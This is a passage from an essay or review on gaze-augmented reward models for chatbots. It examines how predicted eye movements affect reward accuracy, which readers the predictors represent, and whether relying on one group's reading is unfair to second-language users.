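The 2022 contest tested predictors on readers outside their training data, though these readers were also reading a different language. Teams trained their predictors on eye movements recorded during reading in Chinese, Dutch, English, German, Hindi and Russian, then had to predict reading measures for 402 Danish sentences without any Danish training data.

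The best entry had an average error of 4.23 on a scale of 0 to 100, against 5.73 for always guessing the training average. But its R² was only −0.26, where 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means predictions no better than the overall mean, and negative values mean worse ones. R² penalises large errors more heavily than average error does, so the entry was probably close on many words and far off on some.

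This result is hard to interpret because only five people read the Danish sentences, so their averages must be noisy. These readers also differed from one another far less than the readers in the training data, with a median standard deviation in total reading time of 3.7 against 7.8. A model that had learned how much readers usually differ would have predicted about twice the actual spread. But Danish is closely related to three of the training languages, so reading times in an unrelated language could be even harder to predict.

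For the six languages with training data, the best team reached an R² of 0.61, using a separate model for each language based on word length, frequency and surprisal. Guessing each language's average gave 0.34. Differences in level between the datasets can clearly remain in a model's predictions if researchers do not divide them out. These differences may come from the texts rather than the languages. The German data came from PoTeC's science textbooks and the Dutch data from a detective novel, so a German word could have a long reading time because the text was about physics.

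Earlier work was more encouraging. In a 2021 study that Hollenstein and colleagues summarise, multilingual language models predicted reading measures surprisingly well across languages. Multilingual BERT transferred best to languages it had not been specifically trained on.

Some newer models predict the path of the eyes instead of an average for each word. *Eyettention II* (2026) predicts which word each fixation lands on, where in the word it lands and how long it lasts. *Lending Eyesight to Language Models* (2026) adapts a language model to give probabilities for where the eyes will go next. It reports that measures of how predictable and uncertain these paths are show promise for predicting people's comprehension skill. If they do predict it, individual paths contain information about the reader that word averages discard. But a path model that receives only text will still produce paths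 typical of whoever supplied the recordings.

The third premise could be tested directly by training the same predictor once on each of two groups who had read the same texts, then comparing the outputs on new text. None of these studies does that. PoTeC would allow it for expertise and CELER for first language, because each contains two groups who read the same words. The estimate from PoTeC suggests that the two predictors would agree closely on common words and differ by perhaps a tenth on technical ones, before any sorting into levels.

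## How much the predicted reader changes the reward

The argument's fourth premise is that even mild disagreements between predictors change the reward. Researchers have measured the effect of adding a predicted reader to a reward model, but no published study seems to have tested the effect of replacing one group's reading with another's.

### Accuracy with and without predicted gaze

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tested GazeReward on preference pairs that the models had not seen. A model got a pair right if it gave the higher reward to the response that people preferred, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs for Llama 3 8B. The last column is for the version that uses all five reading measures.

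| Dataset and method | Text only | Huang–Hollenstein predictor | Li–Rudzicz predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1, GazeConcat | 65.5% | 69.3% | 71.5% |
| OASST1, GazeAdd | 65.5% | 68.9% | 69.5% |
| HelpSteer2, GazeConcat | 53.3% | 59.1% | 60.3% |
| HelpSteer2, GazeAdd | 53.3% | 62.4% | 58.6% |

At best, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.5% on OASST1 and from 53.3% to 62.4% on HelpSteer2. The team tried 15 combinations of base model, reading measures and method on each dataset, and all 30 results were better than the matching text-only average.

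The size of the effect is less certain. The test sets had only 416 and 364 pairs, so the two best gains amount to about 25 and 33 extra correct answers. Of these two gains, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues mark only the one on HelpSteer2 as statistically significant, not the one on OASST1.

Lee and colleagues later repeated two of these set-ups six times each, using GazeConcat with the Huang–Hollenstein predictor. Their averages of 69.2% on OASST1 and 59.5% on HelpSteer2 almost match the original figures, but the standard deviations between runs were 4.9 and 3.7 points, compared with 0.6 and 0.2 in the original study. The accuracy with gaze looks reproducible on average, but they did not repeat the text-only version, so the improvement over text alone has not been checked in the same way.

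The text-only models were also weak. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used RewardBench, a public test with 2,985 items, to evaluate the models trained on OASST1. Predicted gaze raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B from 41.2%, which is worse than guessing, to 60.5%. The team attributes the low baselines to small models and small training sets. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) reports that leading reward models score above 95% on the same test. Gaze features add no new information about a response, so a model with far more training data might gain little from them. It would then also matter less whose reading they encode.

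These results cover only English. Removing the other languages from OASST1 to suit the predictors also removed the judgements of everyone who had ranked answers only in those languages. The predictors' narrow training data therefore reduced the range of people whose preferences the reward model learned, before gaze affected any score.

### Effects on the finished chatbot

Galliamov and colleagues also used predicted gaze while training chatbots. They trained each version three times with PPO. To compare the chatbots fairly, they scored them with a reward model that had played no part in the training. The table shows how much each chatbot's score rose from its starting point.

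| Training method | Llama: steps needed | Llama: final score | Mistral: steps needed | Mistral: final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 41.4 | 1.09 | 53.4 | 1.21 |
| Gaze-augmented reward model | 28.3 | 1.19 | 29.2 | 1.10 |
| GazeDistrib | 22.3 | 1.22 | 30.6 | 1.16 |

Training with gaze reached its plateau about 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast as training without it. With GRPO, another training algorithm, the speed-up was about 1.3 times. The differences in final scores were small relative to the variation between runs.

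Two chatbots with similar average scores may still write differently. One could use longer words and the other shorter sentences, and both could score 1.2. Galliamov and colleagues did not compare the wording of the final responses, so the similar final scores do not establish that the predicted reader has little effect on how the chatbot writes.

No published account describes a deployed chatbot whose reward uses real or predicted gaze. Companies disclose little about their reward models, so one could exist without being publicly known.

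### What might produce the gain

The added features improve accuracy, which could be because they contain information about human reading. They could also help by conveying simpler facts about words, since length and frequency account for much of what a gaze predictor learns. Or the reward model may benefit from extra inputs and another small network to train, whatever the inputs contain. Developers could distinguish between these explanations by replacing the predicted reading times and retraining the model.

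| Replacement for the predicted reading times | What it would mean if accuracy stayed as high |
|---|---|
| Random numbers, or the same values shuffled among the words | The content of the features does not matter |
| Word length or frequency | The gain does not require recordings of readers |
| Predictions based on a different group of readers | The gain does not depend on which group researchers recorded |

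None of the papers on gaze-augmented reward models reports any of these controls. Galliamov and colleagues also did not compare GazeDistrib, which gives every word its own share of the reward, with an equal split among all the words. Nor did they compare it with an earlier method they cite, which divided the reward according to the reward model's internal attention. That method used no human data and also made training faster, so some or all of GazeDistrib's extra speed could come from giving feedback word by word.

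Researchers in related fields have run such controls, with mixed results. *EyeMulator* (2025) used human gaze to set how much weight language models for programming give to different parts of the code. Random weights did worse than the full method in all five combinations of model and task, by 0.9% to 20.4%. In the small language models of Huang and colleagues, predicted fixations also did better than random numbers, but slightly worse than word frequency.

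Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, found something different with models that answer questions about images. They recorded where people looked while reading charts, counting objects and searching crowded pictures. They then used one model to turn each recording into written reasoning steps tied to points in the image, and trained another model on these steps. As a control, they gave the first model fixations from the wrong example.

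| Training data | Correct answers | Match with human gaze (bits per fixation) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning without gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 |
| A step for every human fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 |
| A step for every fixation, taken from the wrong example | 55.8% | 0.01 |
| Human fixations as an optional guide | 65.3% | 0.84 |

When the model had to follow every fixation, it gave no more correct answers with real fixations than with mismatched ones. Without the mismatched fixations as a control, someone might have concluded that the real gaze data were harmful, when the rigid format seems to have been the problem.

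The last column matters more for the fourth premise. The models trained on real and mismatched fixations were equally accurate, but only the one trained on real fixations referred to the places where people had looked. Gaze data can therefore change what a model does without changing how often it is right, so two groups' reading could produce reward models with the same accuracy but different preferences. These models worked with images, though, and learned from real recordings rather than predictions, so the result can't be used to estimate the size of the effect for text.

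### Whether a more human-like reader helps

If information about human reading produces the gain, making the simulated reader more human should increase it. Lee and colleagues partly tested this by spreading each token's predicted reading time over its neighbours, to mimic the lopsided perceptual span of English readers. The table compares five versions on OASST1, each run six times with Llama 3 8B and GazeConcat.

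| How the reading time is spread | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 69.2% | 4.9 |
| Evenly, over one token to the left and four to the right | 70.2% | 1.2 |
| Bell curve with a fixed spread, four times as wide to the right | 71.5% | 2.3 |
| Bell curve with one learned width for both sides | 74.2% | 1.9 |
| Bell curve with separate learned widths | 74.8% | 1.3 |

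Most of the improvement came from spreading the values and letting the model learn how far to spread them. The human-like asymmetry added only 0.6 points, less than the comparison's standard error of about 0.9. The fixed curve, whose proportions match the human span, did worse than the learned symmetric one. Lee and colleagues also conclude that asymmetry alone cannot explain the gain. They suggest that spreading helps by smoothing out errors in individual predictions, and smoothing could do this whether or not it resembles human vision.

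The other datasets also make an explanation based on human reading less likely. On HelpSteer2, the learned curve was wider on the left, although the text was still English and the same predictor supplied the reading times. The largest gain, from 65.7% to 74.2%, was on UltraFeedback, where a language model rated the responses, so better modelling of how human raters read cannot explain it.

The curve follows the order of the text, so it would not misrepresent right-to-left scripts, though its width might not suit another language. Training on preferences in that language could adjust the width, but the reading times would still come from a frozen predictor.

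### Readers, raters and the base model

The raters' choices influence the reward, as do the people whose eye movements trained the predictor, and the raters may include people missing from the recordings. If many raters read English as a second language and prefer plain wording, the reward model can learn that preference from the text and their choices, even if the simulated reader is a native speaker.

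Changing the raters can change the resulting model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses. They then trained separate copies of seven language models on ratings from different groups, using the same number from each, and GPT-4o-mini scored the models' responses. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic responses than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings showed more emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', as did models trained on White raters' ratings compared with those trained on Black raters'.

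These differences were only about 3 to 5 percentage points, and people within each group disagreed a great deal. The method of combining ratings had a larger effect. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 8.4 points more than using the majority verdict, over twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. This is relevant to gaze predictors, which average away differences between readers, because how developers combine people's data can matter more than which people they recruit.

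Elle instead examined whose opinions finished reward models matched. Seven open models scored every possible answer to multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. Elle turned the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Some models matched the public much better than others, but they tended to rank the groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67 between models. They most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education.

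This does not mean that the raters came from that group, because a reward model also inherits tendencies from the language model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, which examined ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to forms of "Love" and a Llama-based one to forms of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. The choice of base model accounted for about 27% of the differences in how the ten models ranked possible one-word answers.

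Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and the differences between Llama and Gemma persisted. One of their datasets had about 77,000 preference pairs, over ten times as many as GazeReward used, so the base model probably still has a lot of influence after training on GazeReward's small datasets.

A biased score from a gaze-augmented reward model could come from the recorded readers, the raters or the base model. Researchers have measured the effects of changing only the raters or only the base model, but not of changing only the readers. As a result, least is known about the social effects of using recorded readers, which is the most distinctive part of the method.

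### When a small change reverses a preference

In an invented example, two answers to a question about medicines give the same advice, but answer A says the combination is "contraindicated" and answer B says "do not take these together". If the eye-movement predictor is trained on native speakers, A's reward is 0.4 higher than B's. If it is trained on second-language readers, who look at "contraindicated" for longer, A's reward is 0.2 lower than B's.

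The Bradley–Terry formula converts a gap of 0.4 into a 60% chance that people prefer A, and a gap of −0.2 into a 45% chance. Both are close to 50%, but the higher-scoring answer changes from A to B. If a developer uses the reward model to choose between two drafts, users get A with one predictor and B with the other.

Training can magnify the difference. Christian and colleagues describe the result that reward training approaches in the ideal case. The chatbot's odds of writing A rather than B are multiplied by

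exp(*β* × (*r*(A) − *r*(B))),

where *β* is larger when training pursues the reward more strongly and stays less close to the original model. Suppose the chatbot was equally likely to write either answer and *β* is 5. After training, it would write A 88% of the time with the first predictor and 27% with the second, when choosing between these two answers.

The same change in the gap matters much less when one answer is clearly better. If A leads by 3, taking away 0.6 lowers the predicted preference for A only from 95% to 92%. The choice of reader would therefore mostly affect close decisions.

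GazeReward's tests may contain too few close decisions to show how much the predicted reader matters. For OASST1, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used the two responses that people had ranked furthest apart, which makes close decisions less common. A chatbot in training often produces several similar drafts, and the reward model has to choose between them. Changing the reader could affect many of these choices even if it has little effect on the published accuracy figures.

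All the rewards in this example are made up. Nobody has shown that recording different readers changes a reward gap by 0.6, or by any other amount.

### The missing experiment

The direct test is to change the readers and keep everything else the same. CELER would suit it, because native and second-language readers read some of the same English sentences. The experiment would have three stages:

1. Train two copies of one gaze predictor, using 69 native readers for one and 69 second-language readers for the other.
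2. Train a reward model with each predictor, on the same preference pairs and with the same settings.
3. Have both reward models score the same new responses, and count the pairs they rank differently.

Comparing the models' accuracy would not be enough, because two models that are each right on 70% of pairs could make exactly the same mistakes or disagree on as many as 60% of the pairs. Researchers should also record how much the reward gap within each pair changes, because reinforcement learning depends on the size of a reward as well as the ranking.

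The two models would disagree on some pairs even if the readers made no difference, because training involves chance. To measure this, researchers could divide all the CELER readers into two groups at random and repeat the experiment. If predictors trained on the random groups reversed 12% of rankings and predictors trained on native and second-language readers reversed 13%, first language would hardly matter. If the second figure were 20%, it would be good evidence for the fourth premise. Each comparison would need several runs, given how much the results of Lee and colleagues varied.

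It would also need more test pairs than GazeReward had. By a standard calculation, detecting a rise in reversals from 10% to 13% requires roughly 1,800 pairs per comparison. RewardBench is large enough for that, but probably not for a separate analysis of answers full of technical terms, where readers should differ most.

Retraining the reward model matters because the model can learn to compensate for a different predictor. Replacing the predictor without retraining would save time, but the model might then fail only because the new values have an unfamiliar scale. GazeDistrib is easier to test because its reward model does not use gaze. Researchers could run both predictors on the same responses and compare how they divide the reward among the words.

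GazeReward's two predictors provide the closest existing comparison. In the four Llama 3 8B set-ups shown earlier, switching between them changed accuracy by 0.6 to 3.8 points, and neither was always better. Both predictors learned from the same 30 ZuCo readers, but they differ in design, in the measures they produce and in how they assign values to parts of words. Any of these differences could explain the change in accuracy. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues do not report how often the resulting reward models disagreed.

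Predictors trained on different groups should agree about most words, so a proper swap would probably have a small overall effect, with most reversals in close pairs that contain rare or technical words. This is a guess from indirect evidence, and a swap could show that the effect is larger or smaller.

A larger version could also vary the raters, as Ali and colleagues did. Native and second-language speakers would each supply both eye movements and preferences, giving four combinations of reader and rater. If other second-language speakers' eye movements predicted second-language raters' choices better than native speakers' did, the current predictors would be missing information useful for predicting those choices. If both predicted them equally well, recording more second-language readers would do little to help a reward model predict what second-language raters prefer.

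## Whether it is unfair to use one group's reading for everyone

The argument's fifth premise is that people are wronged or disadvantaged when a reward is shaped by one group's reading and theirs is missing from it. These are different. A bus route that suits most passengers leaves some worse off without wronging them, and a company can wrong a customer who loses nothing by misdescribing what it sells. Experiments on reward models could show a disadvantage, but whether people are also wronged depends on what the reading data are for and what developers owe to people whose reading they did not record.

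### Which biases eye tracking avoids

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues claim that eye tracking "does not suffer from human biases", which is most plausible for bias in reporting. People filling in a questionnaire may give whatever answer sounds sensible. According to *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (2018), the way researchers ask about preferences also greatly influences what people say they want. Readers would find it harder to adjust their eye movements to make a good impression, since most would not know which pauses would do so.

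Readers do respond to instructions, however. The psycholinguists Huettig and Ferreira point out in *The Myth of Normal Reading* (2022) that researchers often ask people in reading experiments to "read normally" and leave them to decide what that means. Participants then read sentences they care little about, just closely enough to answer an easy question afterwards. Huettig and Ferreira suspect that differences in instructions between laboratories explain some of the field's conflicting results. So instructions can affect eye movements too, though probably less than the wording of a questionnaire affects the answers.

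The GazeReward paper warns about sampling bias in training data, which eye tracking does nothing to reduce. Even accurate measurements of eye movements can give the wrong average for a population if the readers measured don't represent it.

GazeReward is also subject to bias in reporting, because it still learns from raters' stated choices. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues themselves list raters' biases and differences in expertise among the problems with human feedback.

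### What a long look says about wanting

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) contrasts these "revealed" preferences with "stated" preferences, which researchers find out by asking. Reading time is behaviour, but it does not reveal a preference in this sense because it is not a choice between alternatives. Unlike a shopper who picks an apple over a pear, a reader who looks at "notwithstanding" for 600 milliseconds has not turned anything down.

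The reading times of two answers show which one took more effort to read, but not which one the reader endorses. People linger over a muddled sentence, but also over one that gives the dose of a medicine, because they need to get it right. Huettig and Ferreira add that readers sometimes slow down to enjoy good prose, and that people closely read a message criticising them.

Online platforms face a similar problem when they use clicks and time spent on a page to infer what users like. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) compares them to a party host who keeps refilling the crisps because a guest keeps eating them, unaware that the guest wishes they could stop. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) criticises systems that recommend content based on scroll pauses and clicks, because such behaviour is a poor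 guide to people's considered preferences, meaning the choices they would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. Fixations on single words probably have less to do with temptation than clicks do, but they are even less like choices.

More generally, many different goals could explain the same behaviour. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, notes that inferring people's goals from what they do may be impossible without controversial assumptions about how rational they are. He also doubts that revealed preferences should have any authority over what an AI system ought to do, since people make bad choices for many reasons.

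GazeReward can be defended well against these objections because it uses gaze only to help predict raters' stated preferences. The raters' choices determine whether a long look counts for or against an answer. Similarly, a doctor can use a patient's pulse to help predict whether they will report pain without treating a fast pulse as a complaint.

The reply does not apply to methods like that of Kiegeland and colleagues, in which eye movements help produce the ranking itself. Even GazeReward has to use one interpretation of a long look for all users.

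Stated preferences also have weaknesses. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with few opportunities may come to expect less. A rater who is used to struggling through official English might give a dense answer a good mark because it seems no worse than usual. A recording of that rater's eyes could show effort that the mark does not. But GazeReward would use that recording only to predict the mark, and the gaze it actually uses is predicted from the reading of other people, who might not have struggled.

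### Four complaints from one user

A pharmacist who trained in São Paulo and now works in Manchester might ask a chatbot how two medicines interact, and then what a clause in her tenancy agreement means. English is her second language, but she knows its medical vocabulary well. The chatbot's developers might have used a gaze-augmented reward model for which all the recorded readers were monolingual students, and those students' reading might have changed some of the answers. Nobody has yet shown that using different readers would change the answers, so any harm to her is hypothetical.

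She might make four complaints:

1. Her answers are worse than they should be.
2. The recordings include nobody who reads as she does.
3. The developers treat the students' way of reading as the normal one.
4. She had no say in whose reading they used.

They are easy to run together, but they rest on different facts, and a reply to one can leave the others untouched.

### Worse answers

"Worse" could mean worse than the answers students get, than those she would get from a chatbot trained without gaze data, or than those she would get if the recordings had included people like her. The numbers in this invented example are scores out of 100 for how useful the answers are.

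| Training | Students | Second-language readers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Students' gaze | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Gaze from both groups | 68 | 66 | 2 |

Using the students' gaze could easily make the pharmacist's answers better than using no gaze at all, because long, rare and unexpected words slow nearly everyone down. If it does, she cannot complain that the technique has harmed her, but she can still object that students gained twice as much and that a realistic alternative would have served her better.

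How serious that is depends on the standard of fairness. Gabriel uses John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will have in society. He suggests, tentatively, that they might oppose large gaps between the people who benefit from AI and those who lose out, or insist that it bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off. Given the scores in the table, someone concerned only with the gap would prefer no gaze to the students' gaze, even though both groups then get worse answers. Giving priority to the worst-off reverses that preference, because the students' gaze raises the lower score from 55 to 60. Under either standard, gaze from both groups would be the best choice if it were available.

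To get the highest average score, a developer would need to know what share of users read as the students do. With these numbers, the students' gaze gives the best average only if more than three quarters of users do. If half do, it averages 65, while gaze from both groups averages 67. So many people speak English as a second language that a company could not assume most of its users resemble the students.

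A more hopeful reply is that the pharmacist might benefit more than the students. If training on the students' gaze makes the chatbot avoid words that slow them down, it will avoid words that probably slow her down even more, at least outside medicine. People with little schooling might gain more still. On this view, it hardly matters that weaker readers are missing from the recordings, because making text easier for good readers makes it easier for everyone.

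No published study seems to have tested this, and there are reasons to doubt it. It depends on gaze-augmented training making the chatbot's language simpler, which the existing evidence does not establish. The preferred answers in OASST-ETC had longer words than the rejected ones, so a reward model trained on preferences like these could favour well-organised answers full of long words.

Second-language readers may also struggle with wording that students find easy. A tenancy agreement might require the tenant to "make good" any damage. Both words are short and common, so a predictor trained on students would probably give them short reading times. But someone who knows each word separately may not know that together they mean "repair". The short predicted times would do little to make the chatbot rephrase them.

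Simpler wording could make the answer about medicines worse. The pharmacist reads "contraindicated" easily, and the term is more precise than a general warning. Simpler wording could therefore help her understand her tenancy agreement but make the chatbot less useful to her at work.

This complaint could still be valid despite all these replies, but only if the developers could have used a better alternative. To find out, researchers would need to record different readers and then test how well each group understands the chatbot's answers. Reading times alone would not be enough, because slower reading does not necessarily mean poorer understanding.

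### Missing from the recordings

Leaving people out of a dataset does not by itself wrong them. No dataset includes everyone, and even a study with five thousand readers would miss many combinations of first language, occupation, age and eyesight. If leaving people out were enough to wrong them, nearly every psychology experiment would wrong most people.

Some critics of preference data use the idea of epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a knower. *From Efficiency to Equity* (2024) applies it to reward models that capture the preferences of dominant groups at the expense of others, and recommends raters who are as representative of the world's population as possible. The concern applies only partly to readers whose eye movements are recorded, because they express no preferences about a chatbot's answers.

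The philosopher Miranda Fricker, who introduced the term, describes one form in which prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve (Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*). Her main example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury disbelieves a black defendant despite clear evidence of his innocence.

Fricker does not count innocent mistakes as testimonial injustice, because they involve no prejudice. In one of her examples, a philosopher discounts a man's opinion on ethics because a website lists him under medical sciences, although he is an ethicist. She thinks this is not a testimonial injustice even if the mistake came from a careless search. She accepts that this restriction is largely a matter of terminology, and some philosophers deny that testimonial injustice requires prejudice.

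The pharmacist's case does not fit this idea well. Nobody has disbelieved her, and researchers seem to have left out readers like her for practical reasons rather than from prejudice. Even if Fricker did not require prejudice, the case would still fit poorly, because the pharmacist's unrecorded eye movements were not an attempt to tell anyone anything.

Fricker's other form of epistemic injustice, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when a society lacks the concepts that a disadvantaged group needs to understand or explain its own experience (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Injustice*). Before "sexual harassment" had a name, for example, women found it hard to describe what was happening to them at work. This form of injustice does not require a prejudiced individual. According to *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024), the risk of it is high if dominant groups alone write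 the rules for aligning AI.

This does not fit the pharmacist's case either, because she can say that an answer was hard to read and be understood. But developers could still give her complaint too little weight. Suppose she reports that the answer about her tenancy was confusing, and they find that the predictor gives it short reading times. If they believe that gaze is free of human bias, they may trust the prediction over her account. If prejudice played no part, Fricker would not call this testimonial injustice, but it would still be a serious mistake.

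Whether the missing readers matter also depends on the role of the recorded ones. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for people who rate chatbot answers. They can apply the designers' own judgements to new cases, provide evidence, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. If raters are there to show what a community thinks, Coyne argues, leaving out part of the community is a harm in itself. If they provide evidence about facts, such as which answers are harmful, the group needs enough variety to reveal different kinds of harm but need not match the population.

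Readers in the eye-tracking corpora provide evidence about how long words take to read, which is a fact rather than an opinion. By Coyne's reasoning, developers would need enough second-language readers to learn where those readers get stuck, but would not need to include them in proportion to their numbers.

The remaining complaint is closer to one of negligence than of epistemic injustice. A drug company does not wrong older people merely by testing a medicine on younger ones, but it may wrong them by then selling it to them with the same assurances. The complaint is weak against GazeReward as a research project, because Lopez-Cardona and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their predictors' training data. It would be stronger against a company that used the predictor for millions of people without checking how well it worked for second-language readers, especially now that recordings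 of such readers are available.

### Students' reading as the norm

Huettig and Ferreira object to the idea of normal reading. They argue that psychologists have used college students as stand-ins for a "normal reader" who does not exist, and have often treated monolinguals as the standard. They note that almost every study of second-language learning includes monolinguals for comparison, but hardly any studies of monolingual reading do the same with bilinguals. They think researchers should judge reading by whether people understand what they wanted to understand, rather than by speed or a general standard.

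The reading researcher Kathy Rastle strongly disagreed in *Some thoughts on "The Myth of Normal Reading"* (2022). She searched a century of article titles and abstracts for the phrase "normal reading". Of the 493 relevant articles, 224 were about people with dyslexia or low reading proficiency, and 103 compared different reading conditions in the laboratory. About two thirds therefore concerned the variation that Huettig and Ferreira said the field ignored. Rastle also argued that norms help people, because schools can identify children who need support by comparing their reading with that of others.

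The two sides partly agree. Huettig and Ferreira accept that benchmarks are useful when someone's way of reading keeps them from reaching their own goal, and Rastle accepts that researchers should study more languages and specify reading tasks more precisely.

Rastle's defence of norms does not extend to gaze predictors. A school tests the child before comparing the result with a norm, so the norm helps adults notice that the child is different. A gaze predictor applies the students' reading patterns to the pharmacist without measuring her own, so the norm hides how her reading differs.

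Huettig and Ferreira's worry about stigma does not easily apply here either. The chatbot does not tell the pharmacist that she reads badly, and nobody sends her for remedial lessons. Her complaint is that the designers had one kind of user in mind and everyone else has to adapt, as left-handed people do with scissors. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) describes a similar tendency in alignment generally, where training methods assume a single target for everyone and systems end up following the norms of dominant populations.

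Many students could make the same complaint. Huettig and Ferreira stress that undergraduates differ in dialect, vocabulary and experience, and that some have dyslexia or other conditions that affect how they read. An average that includes their recordings could still be wrong for the students who skip the most words and those who skip the fewest.

Any product has to start from some default, so having one is not unfair in itself. It becomes more objectionable if developers misdescribe it, for example by saying a chatbot "reflects how people read" when the recordings come from a few dozen native English speakers. Coyne calls this kind of mismatch between a system's public description and its design "misattribution", and warns that it can make designers seem less responsible for their choices than they are. Calling gaze unbiased could have the same effect, by making a choice of readers look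 like a neutral measurement.

Excellent answers for the pharmacist would weaken this complaint but not remove it, because a false description of the readers would still be false. The complaint also does not depend on whether the readers affect the reward. Anyone can check it by comparing what a developer says about the predictor with who was in the recordings. It is the easiest complaint to fix, since one sentence accurately describing the readers would deal with most of it.

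### No say in the choice

Gabriel's main question is who has the right to decide what AI systems align with. Because reasonable people will go on disagreeing about values, he argues, developers need a fair way of choosing principles that doesn't let some people impose their views on others, rather than a way to find the one true morality and build it into machines. They could look for principles that people already share, such as human rights, ask what principles people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own place in society, or combine people's views through voting or public discussion.

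This may not apply to eye movements. Neither the pharmacist's slow reading of "make good" nor a student's quick reading of it is a value. Nobody asked the students how a chatbot should answer questions, so the pharmacist cannot fairly complain that they got a vote and she did not.

Coyne's account of authority supports this reply. He argues that for raters to have authority over a system, they should be a random or representative selection of the population, and the designers probably also have to agree to follow their judgements. Neither condition holds for the recorded readers. In GazeReward, the raters' opinions are the ones that count, so anyone who wants second-language speakers to have a say should look first at who the raters are.

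Companies also choose many components of AI systems without consulting users. Hardly anyone expects a vote on a chatbot's tokenizer, although a tokenizer can also suit some languages better than others. Behind the veil of ignorance, people would probably let engineers make most of these decisions, as long as someone checked that no group ended up much worse off.

The complaint is stronger when a technical choice settles a conflict between groups. Plainer wording might help the tenant and frustrate the specialist, so developers have to decide how to weigh one person's convenience against the other's. Reading data can show how long each person takes, but not whose time should count for more. Gabriel makes the general point that we cannot work out what we ought to do just by studying what people do. If the choice of recorded readers determines whose convenience counts for more, the developers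 have made a decision about fairness, perhaps without noticing.

How much this matters depends on the size of the effect and on how often the groups' interests conflict. The pharmacist has little reason to demand a say if recording different readers would change only a few nearly tied comparisons, but she has a better case if it would change the style of most answers. Her case would be strongest if eye movements determined the ranking, because the recorded readers would then be doing the raters' job.

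A company could reply that it never promised to represent everyone. Coyne quotes the OpenAI researchers who built InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model, as saying "we are aligning to our preferences". On that view, a company may build a product for the readers it has in mind, and the pharmacist can use a different one. But switching would help her only if the other product were modelled on different readers. A different predictor does not guarantee that, since GazeReward's two predictors share some readers.

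## Ways to represent more readers, and what they cost

The pharmacist's four complaints need different remedies. Developers could record a wider range of people, give the gaze predictor information about who is reading, record actual users, or change how the reward combines groups. They could also keep their current predictor and report how well it fits each group, or leave gaze out.

| Response | Complaint it mainly answers | Main cost |
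|---|---|---|
| Broader corpora | Missing from the recordings | Laboratory time, with little text per language |
| Predictors that take the reader's profile | Worse answers | Personal information about each user |
| Recording actual users | Missing from the recordings | Surveillance and noisy data |
| A different rule for combining groups | Worse answers | Some users get answers that suit them less |
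| Reporting and testing by group | Students' reading as the norm | Recordings from every group tested |
| Leaving gaze out | All four, as far as they concern recorded readers | Whatever accuracy gaze adds |

Only the last option resolves her complaint about having no say, because it removes the choice of readers. A company could consult users about any of the other options.

### Recording a wider range of people

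MultiplEYE is an international project to record people reading the same texts in many languages. In *MultiplEYE* (2025), Jakobi, Stegenwallner-Schütz and colleagues listed 35 languages, including Arabic, Urdu, Romansh and West Greenlandic. Each participant reads ten texts, including fiction, popular science and institutional documents, and each laboratory aims to record at least 100 people. The laboratories use the same software, fonts and viewing distances, so a difference between two languages is less likely to come from the setup.

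Participants answer six comprehension questions after each text and rate how familiar and difficult it was. These answers and ratings would help a developer tell struggling readers from slow readers who understand the text well. In an optional second session, participants take nine tests, including four of working memory that would let researchers run the comparison of memory limits that Škrjanec and Demberg proposed.

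MultiplEYE also publishes all its recordings, including the poor ones that many studies discard, with a report on their quality. People whose eyes are hard to track therefore stay in the dataset, although developers can still filter them out later.

Jäger, Hollenstein and colleagues (2026) publicly registered the plan for the *MultiplEYE* study in January 2026. The project's European grant ran until September, and they planned to introduce the corpus at the project's final conference that year as the work of more than 350 researchers.

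Recordings in more languages would help some users a great deal. A developer could train a Lithuanian predictor on people reading Lithuanian instead of extrapolating from English. But 27 of the 35 languages come from Europe, and Bengali, Indonesian and Swahili are still missing. The project would also do little for the pharmacist from São Paulo, because recordings of Brazilians reading Portuguese don't show how she reads a tenancy agreement in English.

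A better match for her is OneStopL2, a dataset that *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* (Frenkel, Falah and colleagues, 2026) uses alongside MECO's second-language recordings. Its 278 second-language readers of English have ten different first languages and read the same news articles as the 360 native speakers in the OneStop corpus. Of the second-language readers, 124 saw a question before the passage and read to find the answer, as did half of the native speakers. Reading for an answer is much closer to consulting a chatbot than reading a detective novel is. The two datasets would also suit the predictor-swap experiment.

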